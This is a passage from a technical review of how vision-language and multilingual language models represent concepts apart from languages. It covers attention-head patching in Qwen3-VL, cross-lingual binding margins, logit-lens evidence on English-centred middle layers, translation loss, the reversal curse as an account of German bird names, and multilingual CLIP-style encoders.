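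The researchers searched the model's 1,152 attention heads, 32 in each layer, for the ones responsible. At each token, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from every earlier token. It then adds up those tokens' values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys better match the query. Finally, it multiplies the sum by another matrix and adds the result to the token's hidden state.

The researchers had already identified 32 "gaze heads" in layers 19 to 34, using a task in which the model finds a letter inside a shape. When they copied these heads' queries from another run, the model read the panel it had been reading in that run in 74.0% of cases. Copying the queries of random heads never had this effect. The researchers then hid the picture from everything except the gaze heads and the token naming the shape. The model still found the right letter in 95.1% of cases, compared with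 4.8% when random heads replaced the gaze heads.

For the cyan shapes, the researchers added up the outputs of the gaze heads, applied the logit lens to the sum, and compared the resulting word probabilities between runs. The cosine similarity was 0.95 when the picture was the same and the questions were in two languages, but 0.50 when the pictures differed and the language was the same. The gaze heads' output therefore depends mainly on the picture and very little on the language of the question.

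This sum was still closer to the shape's name in some languages than in others. For German questions, the closest word was always the English name. For French questions, it was the English name in 84.2% of cases and the Chinese name in the rest. The closest word was never the German or French name, even when the model went on to write it.

### From circle to Kreis

The swap shows how the model determines the language of its answer. Suppose the source run has an English question and a picture with a cyan circle, so the model would answer "circle". The target run has a German question and a picture with a cyan triangle, so the model would answer "Dreieck".

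The researchers save the outputs of the 32 gaze heads at the last token of the prompt in the source run. This token is the same line break in every language. In the target run, they overwrite the outputs of the same heads at the same position with these saved outputs. They change nothing else directly, including the German question and the picture of the triangle, and the later layers continue from the altered state. The researchers repeat the replacement for each token of the answer and feed the target's tokens to the source run, so that both runs have the same answer so far.

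The model should now write "circle" if the gaze heads carried the English word itself, and "Kreis", the German for circle, if they carried only the shape. Neither run would have written "Kreis" on its own. The model wrote the equivalent of "Kreis" in 82.0% of cases.

A second set of 16 "language heads", in layers 19 to 35, has the opposite effect. If the researchers copy these heads from the English run instead, the answer becomes "triangle". To find them, the researchers looked for heads that raised the probability of exactly this kind of word, the target's own shape in the source's language. The percentages below cover questions in German, French and Chinese, with the circle and triangle as an illustration:

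| Answer in the German run | What changed | Gaze heads copied (%) | Language heads copied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreis | the shape only | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| triangle | the language only | 0.0 | 95.3 |
| circle | both | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dreieck | nothing | 13.8 | at most 4.7 |

Copying 32 random heads never changed the shape and changed the language in only 0.3% of cases. When the source and target questions were in the same language, copying the gaze heads transferred the shape in 86.8% of cases, only about five percentage points more than across languages. Copying the language heads from a run in the same language never changed the answer, so replacing these heads does not by itself disrupt the answer.

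The gaze heads don't carry the whole concept, though. A new search on the coloured shapes found a set of 32 heads that transferred the shape in every case, and only 14 of them were among the original gaze heads.

The last step takes place in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process every token separately. When the researchers copied the language heads as before but kept the MLPs of the last three layers at the target's original values, the language changed in only 0.9% of cases. Keeping the other attention heads in those layers at their original values instead made little difference, and the language still changed in 91.3% of cases. So the language heads signal which language to use, and the late MLPs turn the shape into a word.

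### A concept or an English word?

Gandikota and colleagues conclude that the gaze heads return a concept rather than a word. The swap supports this only in part, because a model that always retrieved an English word and then translated it would give the same results. The logit lens decodes the heads' output as English or Chinese, which suggests that the model may in fact work this way. This also fits the claim by Wu and colleagues that the dominant language anchors the shared space.

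In another experiment, the researchers added the output vector of a new English noun to Qwen3-VL's hidden state at layer 26 during runs with German, French or Chinese questions. The model then wrote that noun in the language of the question in 74.6% of cases and in English in only 4.6%. When they added the same vector after the language heads had acted, the model wrote the English word in 69.2% of cases and the translation in 3.8%. Qwen3-VL, like Chameleon, can thus use an English word vector in place of something from an image, and this experiment also shows the model translating the word, which the Chameleon experiment did not.

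The same late stage can fall back to English. When the outputs of the 16 language heads were set to zero, the model answered 99.6% of German questions and 88.4% of French ones in English. Chinese answers stayed Chinese, because the model also carries that language in another way. Llama's answer "Mallard" to a German question resembles this fallback to English. Further work could check whether Llama has similar heads and whether they were weak in that case.

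Adding a single vector at layer 24 could also change the language of the answers, much as shifting the centroid did in InternVL. It turned English answers into French or Chinese in every case, but into German in only 75.0% of cases. On a harder task with drawn objects, it produced German in 36.0% of cases.

### Easy words, and only in some models

These experiments use only a few common words, all of which the model already handled correctly. Gandikota and colleagues started with 24 drawn objects and kept only those that the model named correctly in all four languages and in every panel. They dropped three, including a crescent moon that the model misidentified as a croissant in French, and used 16 of the remaining 21. This selection excludes words like "Buchfink", which a model can interpret but fails to produce.

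Even among these easy words, the heads that carry the concept depend on what the picture shows. For the objects, the original 32 gaze heads transferred the source's object in only 9.8% of cases. In another 15.5%, the model named the object in its own picture at the position where the source had been attending, so the heads had transferred a location. A new search found 32 heads that transferred the object in 86.1% of cases and never changed the language, so concept and language were still separate.

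The separation is also much weaker in the smallest model of the family. In the 2-billion-parameter version, copying the 16 language heads changed the language but kept the concept in 23.7% of cases, and copied the source's whole word in 55.7%. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the figures were 93.0% and 2.6%, close to those of the larger model. The language tests did not cover the 32-billion-parameter version or other model families, so it is unknown whether Llama or InternVL separates concept and language in the same way.

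The researchers also tested the language heads on ordinary photographs, but did not swap concepts there. They asked questions in German, such as which animals were in the picture. When they set the language heads to their average English outputs, 96.5% of the German answers became English. This figure excludes the many original answers that look the same in both languages, such as "Giraffe" and "Bus".

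A researcher could repeat the noun experiment with the chaffinch by adding a vector for "chaffinch" during a German run and checking whether the model writes "Buchfink". If it did, but could not name the bird from a photograph, the problem would be in what the gaze heads retrieve. If it wrote another bird's name, such as "Goldammer", or invented one, the problem would be in the late layers. The experiment would be harder with a name of several tokens, since the shapes and nouns mostly needed only one vector each.

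### Pictures and names enter by different routes

In the shape experiments, the concept nearly always came from a picture. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared pictures with text in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B. One of their five tasks gave the model a famous person or landmark, as a picture or by name, and asked for a fact such as the landmark's country. For each version of a task, they identified a circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and MLP neurons that accounted for most of the model's performance.

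The circuits for pictures and text shared only 18% of their components on average. The overlap was close to zero where the model processed the picture or name itself, 12% where it processed the question, and 38% at the last token, where it produced the answer. Different components can still do the same job, so the researchers swapped parts of the circuits between the picture and text versions. Swapping the parts for the question or the answer reduced performance only slightly, but swapping the parts that processed the picture or name reduced it greatly.

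This fits the idea that pictures and text reach a shared intermediate representation by separate routes, but pictures can reach it too late. The picture's states came to resemble those of the matching text only in later layers, leaving few layers in which the model could use them to process the rest of the prompt. Putting the picture's later-layer states back into earlier layers closed about a third of the accuracy gap between pictures and text, without any retraining.

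In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) likewise found a transferable vector in the part of the model that represents the question. A vector that captured a task from text could make a VLM perform the task on images, and vice versa. But the vector represents what to do with an input rather than the input itself, so this is little evidence of whether the name and photograph of a bird share a state.

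### Links that weaken between languages

Chakraborty and colleagues obtained less favourable results when a model had to connect a picture with statements in two languages. In their benchmark, M²BIND, each picture shows two objects, such as a cyan cube and a yellow cone. A short text says that the cyan object contains item P and the yellow object contains item I. To answer which item the cone contains, the model must find the cone's colour in the picture and then the item that the text assigns to that colour.

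The picture and the correct item stay the same while the languages of the text and the question vary. If the text is in French, the model has to connect "jaune" with the yellow in the picture. The answer is always a symbol, so a failure can't come from a missing foreign word for it.

Accuracy in this task was often near 100%, so the researchers also measured how clearly the model preferred the correct item to the other one:

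margin = average of [log p(correct item) − log p(other item)]

A margin of 0 means no preference on average. In the main model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, the margin was 5.45 when both text and question were in English, which corresponds to the correct item being about 230 times as probable as the other. These are the margins for four languages:

| Language of the text | English question | French question | Mandarin question | Arabic question |
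|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.45 | 5.20 | 3.85 | 3.40 |
| French | 5.10 | 5.25 | 3.60 | 3.25 |
| Mandarin | 4.10 | 3.85 | 4.95 | 2.80 |
| Arabic | 3.75 | 3.50 | 2.85 | 4.55 |

The links get weaker but mostly hold. Even at the lowest margin, 2.80 for Mandarin text with an Arabic question, the correct item is about 16 times as probable, and the model was right in 90.0% of these cases. Mixing English or French with Mandarin or Arabic did slightly more harm when the question was in Mandarin or Arabic than when the text was.

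Among English, Dutch and German, the margin was always between 5.00 and 5.45. German text with an English question scored 5.00 and German on its own scored 5.05, so mixing the two languages barely lowered the margin. French, Italian and Spanish gave similar results. If a VLM has trouble connecting "Buchfink" with "chaffinch", the cause is therefore unlikely to be a general barrier between German and English, at least for words as common as colours.

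To find out where the model forms the link, Chakraborty and colleagues exchanged the hidden states of the two objects at one layer at a time. They measured how much this lowered the score of the correct item:

effect at layer k = average of [log p(correct item) − log p(correct item after the exchange at layer k)]

If swapping the states at a layer has a large effect, those states carry information that the answer depends on. The effect peaked around layer 15 when the text and question were in the same language. When the languages differed, it was smaller and peaked around layer 20, with the flattest curve for Mandarin and Arabic. The researchers suggest that the model needs extra layers to reconcile the two languages, and that the states of the two objects remain less distinct.

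The effect may also be smaller because swapping states only at each object's position misses information that the model keeps at other tokens. Gandikota and colleagues had this problem in Qwen3-VL when they made the question longer. Copying the heads that connect the question to the picture worked in 52.0% of cases at the shape word alone, but in 87.0% when they included the tokens after it. If Arabic or mixed-language prompts spread this link over more tokens, the measured effect would shrink even if the link were intact.

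Chakraborty and colleagues also blame the way the model splits text into tokens, but their figures conflict. Arabic prompts needed 27.6% more tokens than English ones, and 12% of the Arabic prompts exceeded the model's limit and lost part of their content. In the table on tokenisation, the margin is 1.70 lower than in English for prompts entirely in Mandarin and 2.55 lower for prompts entirely in Arabic. In the main table, it is only 0.50 lower for Mandarin (5.45 − 4.95) and 0.90 lower for Arabic (5.45 − 4.55). Both tables put French 0.20 below English. The paper does not explain why the tables differ, and the smaller figures are much weaker evidence that tokenisation is to blame.

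### How both results can hold

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. Chakraborty and colleagues repeated the item-naming task with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model from the same family as the one in the shape experiments, and found no comparable collapse. Its accuracy was at least 95% for every combination of languages. Its margin for English text with an Arabic question was 6.67, higher than the 5.85 for English alone. Its lowest margin, 3.71, was for Mandarin alone, so mixing languages can't have caused it. They did not report swapping hidden states in this model, so it is unclear whether its links also form later when the languages differ.

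The tasks also combine languages differently. Each run in the shape experiments used only one language, and the swap inserted a state from a run in another language. By the time the gaze heads acted, the model had already understood the question and found the right panel. M²BIND requires the model to match a colour word in one language with a picture, remember an arbitrary item, and retrieve it with a question in another language. A model could have a common state for "yellow" and "jaune" and still keep a weaker record of which item belongs to the yellow object.

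The shape experiments would also not have detected a difference in confidence, because they counted whether the model gave a particular answer. M²BIND's margin can fall by half while most answers stay correct. The largest losses in M²BIND involve Arabic, which Gandikota and colleagues did not test. Neither study found much of a barrier between English and French or between English and German. Both also cover Chinese, but M²BIND found a clear loss there, with margins of only 3.60 to 4.10 when Mandarin was mixed with English or French.

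A swap inside M²BIND could show which part of the task is harder. A researcher could take a prompt with Arabic text, replace the model's internal states for the Arabic word for "yellow" with those for the English word, and measure the margin again. If the margin rose to its level with English text, the problem would be the model's representation of the Arabic word. If it stayed low, the model would more likely be losing the link between the colour and the item.

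## How text-only language models turn a concept into a word

Llama could not turn *Fringilla coelebs* into "Buchfink" even without a picture, so at least part of the failure must arise in how a language model handles words. Most of what researchers know about this comes from tests in which text-only models translate single words or answer short factual questions. In these tests, a model usually represents the right concept in its middle layers and converts it into a word only in the last few. Researchers disagree about whether the concept is neutral between languages or lies closer to English.

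### A detour through English

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (*Do Llamas Work in English?*, 2024) studied Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.17% German. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), for the model to translate. The researchers chose Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English equivalents, so that they could use the logit lens to compare the two words' probabilities at every layer.

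In the largest version, which has 80 layers, both words had almost no probability up to layer 40. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more probable, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The same order appeared in the smaller versions and in a task where the model filled a gap in a sentence.

It would be easy to conclude that Llama 2 translates "fleur" into English and then into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues were more cautious, because the logit lens responds to only a small part of a hidden state. They measured how small with a quantity they call token energy, E:

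E² = average of cos²(h, o) / average of cos²(o, o′)

Here h is the hidden state, and o and o′ are rows of the output matrix, which has one row per token. An E of 1 would mean that the state is as close to the vocabulary as a typical token. In the largest Llama 2, E stayed around 0.2 until layer 70 and then rose to 0.3. Most of a middle-layer state therefore points in directions that barely affect the word the lens gives. Wendler and colleagues suggest that these states represent concepts, and that the English word is just the nearest word to them.

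### Copying the language and the concept separately

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested such states with activation patching, using translation prompts in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In one example, the source prompt asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the target prompt asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. The researchers copied the last token's state at one layer, and the answer depended on which layer they chose:

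| Layer at which they copied the state | Most probable answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese | nothing |
| 12 to 16 | "limone", Italian for lemon | the language only |
| 17 to 31 | "libro", Italian for book | the language and the concept |

By layer 12, the last token's state thus specifies that the answer should be in Italian, but it does not yet specify the concept of a book. In this task, the choice of language comes early and the step from concept to word comes late. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order for factual questions, with the concept appearing before the language.

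To change only the concept, the researchers copied the states of the word to be translated instead of those at the end of the prompt. The target run then produced the Chinese word for "book". This could be because Llama 2 has one concept of a book that it can express in any language, or because it has a separate translation route for every pair of languages.

Dumas and colleagues distinguished them by averaging. Suppose the state for a word is the sum of a concept part and a language part. For a book named in five languages, the average state is

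average = z(book) + average of the five language parts

The concept part survives the averaging intact, and the probability of the correct Chinese word increased. If concept and language were entangled, the average would be a mixture of five different things, and the model should translate it badly. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not help, so the improvement came from combining languages. Several other models gave the same result, including Llama 3 8B and the more multilingual Aya 23 8B.

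This is good evidence against a separate route for every language pair, at least for simple words. But it doesn't show that the concept is neutral between languages, because averaging five states close to the English "book" would work just as well.

Concept and language are separate here, as with the language heads in Qwen3-VL, so a model can produce the right concept in the wrong language ("Mallard") or the wrong concept in the right language ("Goldammer").

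### Is the concept English?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that these models largely do. The researchers had four large models write 720 sentences each, in several languages, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word had appeared in an earlier layer. In Mandarin, where shared spellings can't cause false matches, the English equivalent had appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya they rarely appeared for words such as articles and prepositions.

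In their second experiment, Schut and colleagues tried to push the models towards a topic by adding a direction to the models' states. They computed each direction from example sentences, for instance by subtracting the state for "hate" from the state for "love". They counted an attempt as successful if the model wrote a coherent sentence containing the intended word. Directions computed from English sentences generally worked best, even better than directions computed from the language the model was writing in. They reason that if the space were neutral between languages, directions from every language should work equally well.

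The English advantage may instead arise because the models have seen far more English, so English sentences give a more accurate estimate of a direction that all languages share. The averaging experiment by Dumas and colleagues fits this explanation, since a combination of languages gave a better state than a single one. Comparing an English direction with an average over several other languages would help test it. If the average worked as well, the English advantage would come from a more precise estimate of the shared direction.

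Schut and colleagues also found evidence that the content is shared across languages. They mixed the state for "the capital of Canada" with the state for the same phrase in Dutch, in varying proportions. The answer usually stayed correct, and the main change was in its language. Both sides of the dispute therefore accept that a model can separate content from language, but they disagree about where the content lies.

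Which language dominates inside a model seems to depend on its training text. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) found that English dominated the middle and upper layers of Llama 2, while BLOOM, whose training text was only 31.3% English, had no single dominant language there. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) examined Aya 23 8B as it translated from English to Chinese. Several languages became active in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which the task didn't involve, but English remained the strongest. In a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese, Chinese dominated most layers. But Chinese was also the language of the answer, so a translation into German would have been a clearer test of the training text's effect.

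Even in English-heavy models, the concept often appears in a language other than English. When Bafna and colleagues looked at correct answers in the middle layers during word translation, only 48.5% were in English in Llama 3.1 8B and 30.7% in Aya 23 8B. In one case, a model translating the Spanish "lento" (slow) into Uzbek had the Vietnamese word for "slow" in a layer near the end, which would not happen if the model always translated through English.

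### Measurements that disagree

Part of the dispute comes from the measuring method. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied different methods to the same hidden states in up to 12 models. One was the logit lens. Another used no words, only each state's position in vector space. The researchers ran text in each language through a model, described the resulting states as one cloud of points per language, and calculated which cloud a new state most probably belonged to.

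The two methods often indicated different languages. For exam questions in other languages, for example, the logit lens gave English a high probability in layers between halfway and three quarters of the way through Llama 3.1, while the clouds already favoured the language of the question. In the more multilingual model Apertus, both methods gave English little weight in the late layers. A version of the lens trained to predict the final state also favoured the language of the question, but such a lens may hide an English stage by predicting the final answer early.

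Both readings can be right about the same state. It can keep a trace of the German question, which places it in the German cloud, while the word nearest to its content is English. Language centroids have a similar effect in VLMs. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, a 2026 paper, departs further from the division into layers. The answer given in its title is "Everywhere", whereas earlier studies mostly found such features in the first and last layers. Bayazit and colleagues did not alter any states, and they say their comparison can't establish which method better describes the computation.

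The best-supported view is that models share concepts between languages, and that the part of a concept the logit lens can read is biased towards the main training language. The strength of this bias varies between models.

Going through English need not make the answer worse either. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tested this by adding long passages in English, Japanese or Chinese to prompts, which could disturb the language in a model's middle layers. If a steady internal language helped, accuracy should have fallen as that language became less consistent. On questions about geography and culture, the correlation between inconsistency and accuracy ranged from −0.97 to 0.98, depending on the model and languages. Each correlation rests on only five data points, but together they show no sign of a general rule. Gemma 2 27B relied most on English in the study by Schut and colleagues.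 It is also the language model in the larger Ovis, which had a gap of only about three points between scientific and German names.

### Right in the middle, wrong at the end

If a model finds the concept first and the word later, it can fail at either point. Bafna and colleagues counted how often each failure occurred. They had two models translate 400 common words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, which gave 108 combinations. One model was the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, from the same release as the model that Peinl and Tischler questioned about birds. For each combination they calculated

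translation loss = words with the right concept in an earlier layer but a wrong final answer / all words with a wrong final answer

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 words wrong, and an earlier layer had the right concept for 45 of those 60. The translation loss is 45/60, or 75%. For the other 25% of the errors, the model never seems to have found the concept.

On average, the loss was 59.4% in Llama 3.1 and 49.6% in Aya 23. It was highest for Llama from Spanish into Marathi, at 91.1%, and for Aya from Spanish into Catalan, at 82.3%. Aya was not trained to support Telugu, and it found the right concept for only 25.3% of the Telugu words, compared with 84.6% of the Spanish ones. Few of its failures with Telugu could therefore come from the last step.

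Both models translated well into German. More than half of Aya's failures came from the last step in every language combination except those out of Telugu or into English. Aya had therefore found the concept for most of the few German words it got wrong.

The method probably exaggerates the loss, though. It counts the concept as found if any earlier layer gives a correct word in any language except the source, whereas the final answer has one chance in one language. Google Translate also supplied more acceptable words for some languages than others, with an average of 9.8 per concept in German but only 2.3 in Marathi and 1.4 in Catalan. An unlisted Catalan synonym would count as a lost word, which may partly explain why Catalan did so badly.

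A larger model mainly improved the last step, turning the concept into a word. On four language combinations, Llama 3.1 70B found the concept about as often as the 8B version but gave the right final answer more often. Translation loss remained high among its wrong answers.

### Ottawa becomes Toronto

Wang and colleagues found a similar failure in factual questions. When they asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, "Ottawa" was the leading word in the middle layers, but the model answered with the Chinese for "Toronto". Across 2,619 facts, incorrect answers tended to overtake correct ones in the final layers, where the model switches to the language of the question.

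The researchers then tried to bypass those layers. For each language, they took 25 correctly answered examples per type of fact and fitted a linear function that predicts the final state from the state at layer 30 of 32:

h(final) ≈ W h(30) + b

Using this prediction in place of the last layers raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1%. These are the results for nine of the twelve languages:

| Language of the question | Correct answers, original model (%) | Correct answers, last layers bypassed (%) |
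|---|---|---|
| English | 81.4 | 85.1 |
| Spanish | 78.4 | 81.2 |
| French | 78.1 | 82.5 |
| Dutch | 77.2 | 80.8 |
| Hungarian | 75.7 | 79.0 |
| Russian | 67.0 | 72.7 |
| Japanese | 63.1 | 70.5 |
| Korean | 62.1 | 67.0 |
| Chinese | 53.9 | 61.4 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to avoiding errors when the model switches languages, but English also improved by almost four points, and English questions need no switch. Chinese gained 7.5 points, so about half of its gain might be specific to the language. The gap between English and Chinese shrank only from 27.5 points to 23.7, and the gap between English and Dutch did not shrink. Dutch is the closest language in the table to German, which the study didn't include.

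The bypass may also start too late. According to the logit lens, Llama 2 begins to switch languages at about layer 28, so the state at layer 30 could already favour the wrong word. The experiment shows that the last layers spoil some answers the model could have given, but this effect doesn't account for most of the difference between languages.

### Where the chaffinch might get lost

Like "Toronto", "Goldammer" could be an error in which the model picks the wrong member of the right group. If so, the middle layers of Llama should favour "chaffinch" just before the model writes "Goldammer".

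Nobody seems to have tested how well language models turn a concept into a rare noun, such as the name of a songbird. Bafna and colleagues used general words and removed highly specific terms, so Llama's good results in German are weak evidence about songbird names. Models might handle a rare noun in a high-resource language much as they handle a common noun in a low-resource one, but this is conjecture.

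The logit lens would also be hard to apply to a name of several tokens. For longer words, Bafna and colleagues added the model's output token to the prompt before reading the next one. If Llama has already begun to write "Goldammer", the middle layers must continue from "Gold", so the English "chaffinch" cannot appear in full. Only the reading before the first token avoids this problem, and the first piece of "chaffinch" may be too short to identify the word.

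Llama translated "chaffinch" as "Gimpel" (bullfinch). The prompt contained the English word, so difficulty finding that word can't explain the error. Llama may still have represented the two birds too similarly. English questions about their plumage or song would show whether it can tell them apart. If it can, its concept is precise enough, and the error arose in getting from that concept to the German noun.

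### Four explanations

At least four things could make the German noun harder to produce than the Latin name, and more than one may apply.

**The German noun is rare.** A bird's name that makes up one in ten million tokens in both English and German text would occur about 180,000 times in Llama 2's English training data and 340 times in its German data. Llama 3.1 was trained on a larger share of non-English text, about 8% according to Trinley and colleagues, so its imbalance should be smaller. The higher translation loss for low-resource languages supports this explanation for whole languages, but it doesn't test individual nouns. Rarity alone also doesn't explain why Llama could go from "Buchfink" to *Fringilla coelebs* but not back, since both directions depend on the same scarce German texts.

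**The German noun consists of several tokens.** Wendler and colleagues suspected that the number of tokens in a word matters because the detour through English seemed weaker in languages with more single-token words. All the Chinese words they tested were single tokens, compared with 43% of the German ones. The evidence is weak because the pattern was clearest when the model only had to repeat a word, and because the languages differ in many other ways.

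Splitting a name into tokens could cause errors in two ways. If a tokenizer divides "Buchfink" into "Buch" and "fink", the model must begin with a token that usually means "book". The model can also start a name correctly and finish it wrongly. Wang and colleagues report that BLOOM placed Antarctica's Vinson Massif in South America when they asked in Chinese, where the two continents' names begin with the same token. Llama's invented names, such as "Trauerkehlchen", also look like compounds that it started correctly and finished wrongly. But *Fringilla coelebs* is also long, so token count alone can't explain why Latin is easier.

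**The model learned the link in one direction only.** This failure is called the reversal curse. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%. The paper also tested models trained on invented facts that always named one thing before the other. When the question was reversed, these models gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the problem is in what they store during training. Later work reduced the effect by adding training text in reverse order, which suggests that it depends on the data and is not a fixed limit.

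German reference works usually give a bird's German name first and the Latin name in brackets. A model trained on such text often has to predict *Fringilla coelebs* after "Buchfink", but rarely the reverse. This matches the three names in Peinl and Tischler's examples that worked only from German to Latin. Such one-way success would also count against a fully shared concept, because a model that had one concept and could produce each name from it should manage both directions.

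However, sweet william and the grebe failed in both directions. In the much larger test on fish, Qwen2.5-VL converted English names to scientific ones no more often than it converted scientific names to English ones. The reversal curse is well supported in general, but it is untested as an explanation for German species names.

Translation scores can hide this kind of one-way knowledge. In a related study, *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 12 models translate the names in a set of facts between 17 languages. Models that translated the names well also tended to recall the same facts in both languages, with correlations above 0.7 for the names that the questions asked about. But the researchers averaged the two directions of translation, and when they examined individual facts, they counted one as matched if any of four translations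 succeeded. Llama's one-way knowledge of the chaffinch would have counted as a match. Separate scores for each direction would show whether such cases are common.

**Latin names appear in texts in many languages.** German, Finnish and English texts can all contain *Fringilla coelebs*, but only the German one is likely to contain "Buchfink". A model's training data could therefore contain the Latin name in many more contexts. This explanation is plausible but apparently untested. It could explain why Latin names are easy for Qwen, but not why Llama did as well with English names as with Latin ones. The poor Latin scores of OpenCLIP and PaliGemma 2 show that any such advantage can disappear in a model trained mainly on English captions.

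### Telling them apart

The simplest experiment is a multiple-choice question. A prompt could give *Fringilla coelebs* and ask which of "Buchfink", "Gimpel", "Goldammer" and "Grünfink" (greenfinch) is its German name. A model that never learned the link would have to guess. A model that learned it only from German to Latin could still succeed by checking which German name leads to the Latin one. So could a model that has trouble beginning a name of several tokens, because the prompt contains the whole name.

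The wrong options need to be similar birds, and the test needs a measured baseline. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports that a model trained without any Persian answered 26.0% of Persian questions correctly when the wrong options were difficult and 31.4% when they were random, although chance was 20%. Names can also give clues. "Buchfink" and "Grünfink" both contain the German word for "finch", so a model could rule out "Goldammer" without knowing the species.

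To separate rarity from a one-way link, a researcher could measure how much the Latin name raises the probability of each German name:

gain = log p(German name | prompt with *Fringilla coelebs*) − log p(German name | same prompt without it)

Suppose the Latin name for "Buchfink" raises the probability of "Goldammer" from 1% to 6% and that of "Buchfink" from 0.01% to 2%. The model would still answer "Goldammer", even though "Buchfink" had become 200 times as probable and "Goldammer" only six times. The model would link the Latin name to "Buchfink", but the noun's rarity would keep it from being the answer. If "Buchfink" gained no more than other birds' names, while the model reliably gave the Latin for "Buchfink", the link would more likely run only from "Buchfink" to the Latin name.

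Repeating the calculation for each token would test the effect of splitting the name. The researcher could supply "Buch" and see whether the model continues with "fink". Any mention of a bird might produce that continuation, so the Latin name of the bullfinch should serve as a control. If, compared with the control, *Fringilla coelebs* makes "fink" much more likely after "Buch" but makes "Buch" only slightly more likely, the obstacle is the first token. Comparing many species whose German names are equally common but differ in their number of tokens would show whether splitting matters beyond this one bird.

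These tests can't establish what caused the difference. To find out, researchers would need to control the training text, for example by inventing species and giving each a Latin and a German name. They could vary how often the German name appears, which name comes first, and how many tokens it has. To test whether Latin names benefit from appearing in several languages, they could mention one invented Latin name 1,000 times in German text and a second 200 times in each of five languages. If the model learned the second name better from the same number of mentions, the variety of languages would have helped. If it learned both equally well, any advantage of real Latin names would more likely come from how often they appear in total.

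## Image-text encoders and low-resource languages

Developers train image-text encoders such as CLIP to place images and their captions close together in a shared space. When a caption is far from its picture, researchers can therefore treat that as a failure of the model and trace where in the encoder it arose.

*Clipstral* (2026), a report on an encoder from Mistral, gives the usual training objective, known as the contrastive loss. The model receives a batch of B pictures, each with its own caption. It turns picture i into a vector vᵢ and caption i into a vector tᵢ, both of length 1. Training then minimises

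loss = −(1 / 2B) × Σᵢ [ log( e^(γ vᵢ·tᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(γ vᵢ·tⱼ) ) + log( e^(γ vᵢ·tᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(γ vⱼ·tᵢ) ) ]

Because the vectors have length 1, v·t is their cosine similarity. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for picture i from all the captions in the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right picture for caption i. The model also learns γ, which sets how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities.

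Suppose a batch has only two pictures, a chaffinch and a mallard, and γ is 10. The chaffinch picture has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with the mallard's. The first fraction is then e³ / (e³ + e²), or 73%. To lower the loss, training adjusts both networks to raise the first similarity and reduce the second. If these reach 0.4 and 0.1, the fraction is 95%. Clipstral's batches held about 150,000 pairs, so each correct caption was compared with far more incorrect ones.

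Only differences in similarity matter here. Adding 0.1 to both similarities leaves the fraction at 73%, which is one reason features that respond only to pictures or only to text can survive this training. A picture and caption that count as "close" can also have a low similarity. In MetaCLIP-2, a multilingual encoder from Meta, the similarity between a picture and its caption in a high-resource language averages only about 0.25.

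The formula has no term for translations. "Chaffinch" and "Buchfink" move together only because training pulls each of them towards photographs of the same bird, so words in a language with few captions are pulled less often. Google's SigLIP 2 uses a variant of the loss that separately classifies every combination of picture and text in the batch as a match or not, but it depends on captions in the same way. In its training data, 90% of the pairs came from English web pages and 10% from pages in all other languages (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, *SigLIP 2*, 2025).

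### The gap across a hundred languages

*Babel-ImageNet* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2023) is an early and very broad measurement of the gap between languages. It builds on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each class corresponds to a meaning in the dictionary database WordNet, and a related database, BabelNet, lists words for the same meanings in hundreds of languages. The researchers used these links to label the classes in 100 languages without machine translation, which tends to confuse meanings. For example, machine translation could render the ImageNet class "walking stick", which is an insect, as the word for a cane.

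They dropped every label that was identical to the English one, because a model could simply treat it as English. Checks in seven languages found errors in 5.4% of the labels on average. Many classes had no suitable word, so German has 738 classes and Xhosa only 35. Geigle and colleagues used the number of classes as a rough measure of a language's resources and grouped the languages accordingly. These are the average accuracies of five multilingual models, in percent:

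| Model | Up to 100 classes | 101 to 333 | 334 to 667 | 668 to 1,000 | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP (large) | 13.8 | 23.6 | 41.0 | 52.2 | 77.0 |
| mSigLIP | 17.3 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 56.7 | 75.1 |
| AltCLIP | 12.7 | 17.0 | 21.3 | 34.0 | 73.4 |
| M-CLIP (large) | 19.8 | 29.7 | 38.2 | 40.1 | 52.3 |
| NLLB-SigLIP (large) | 40.6 | 43.2 | 42.8 | 39.8 | 52.0 |

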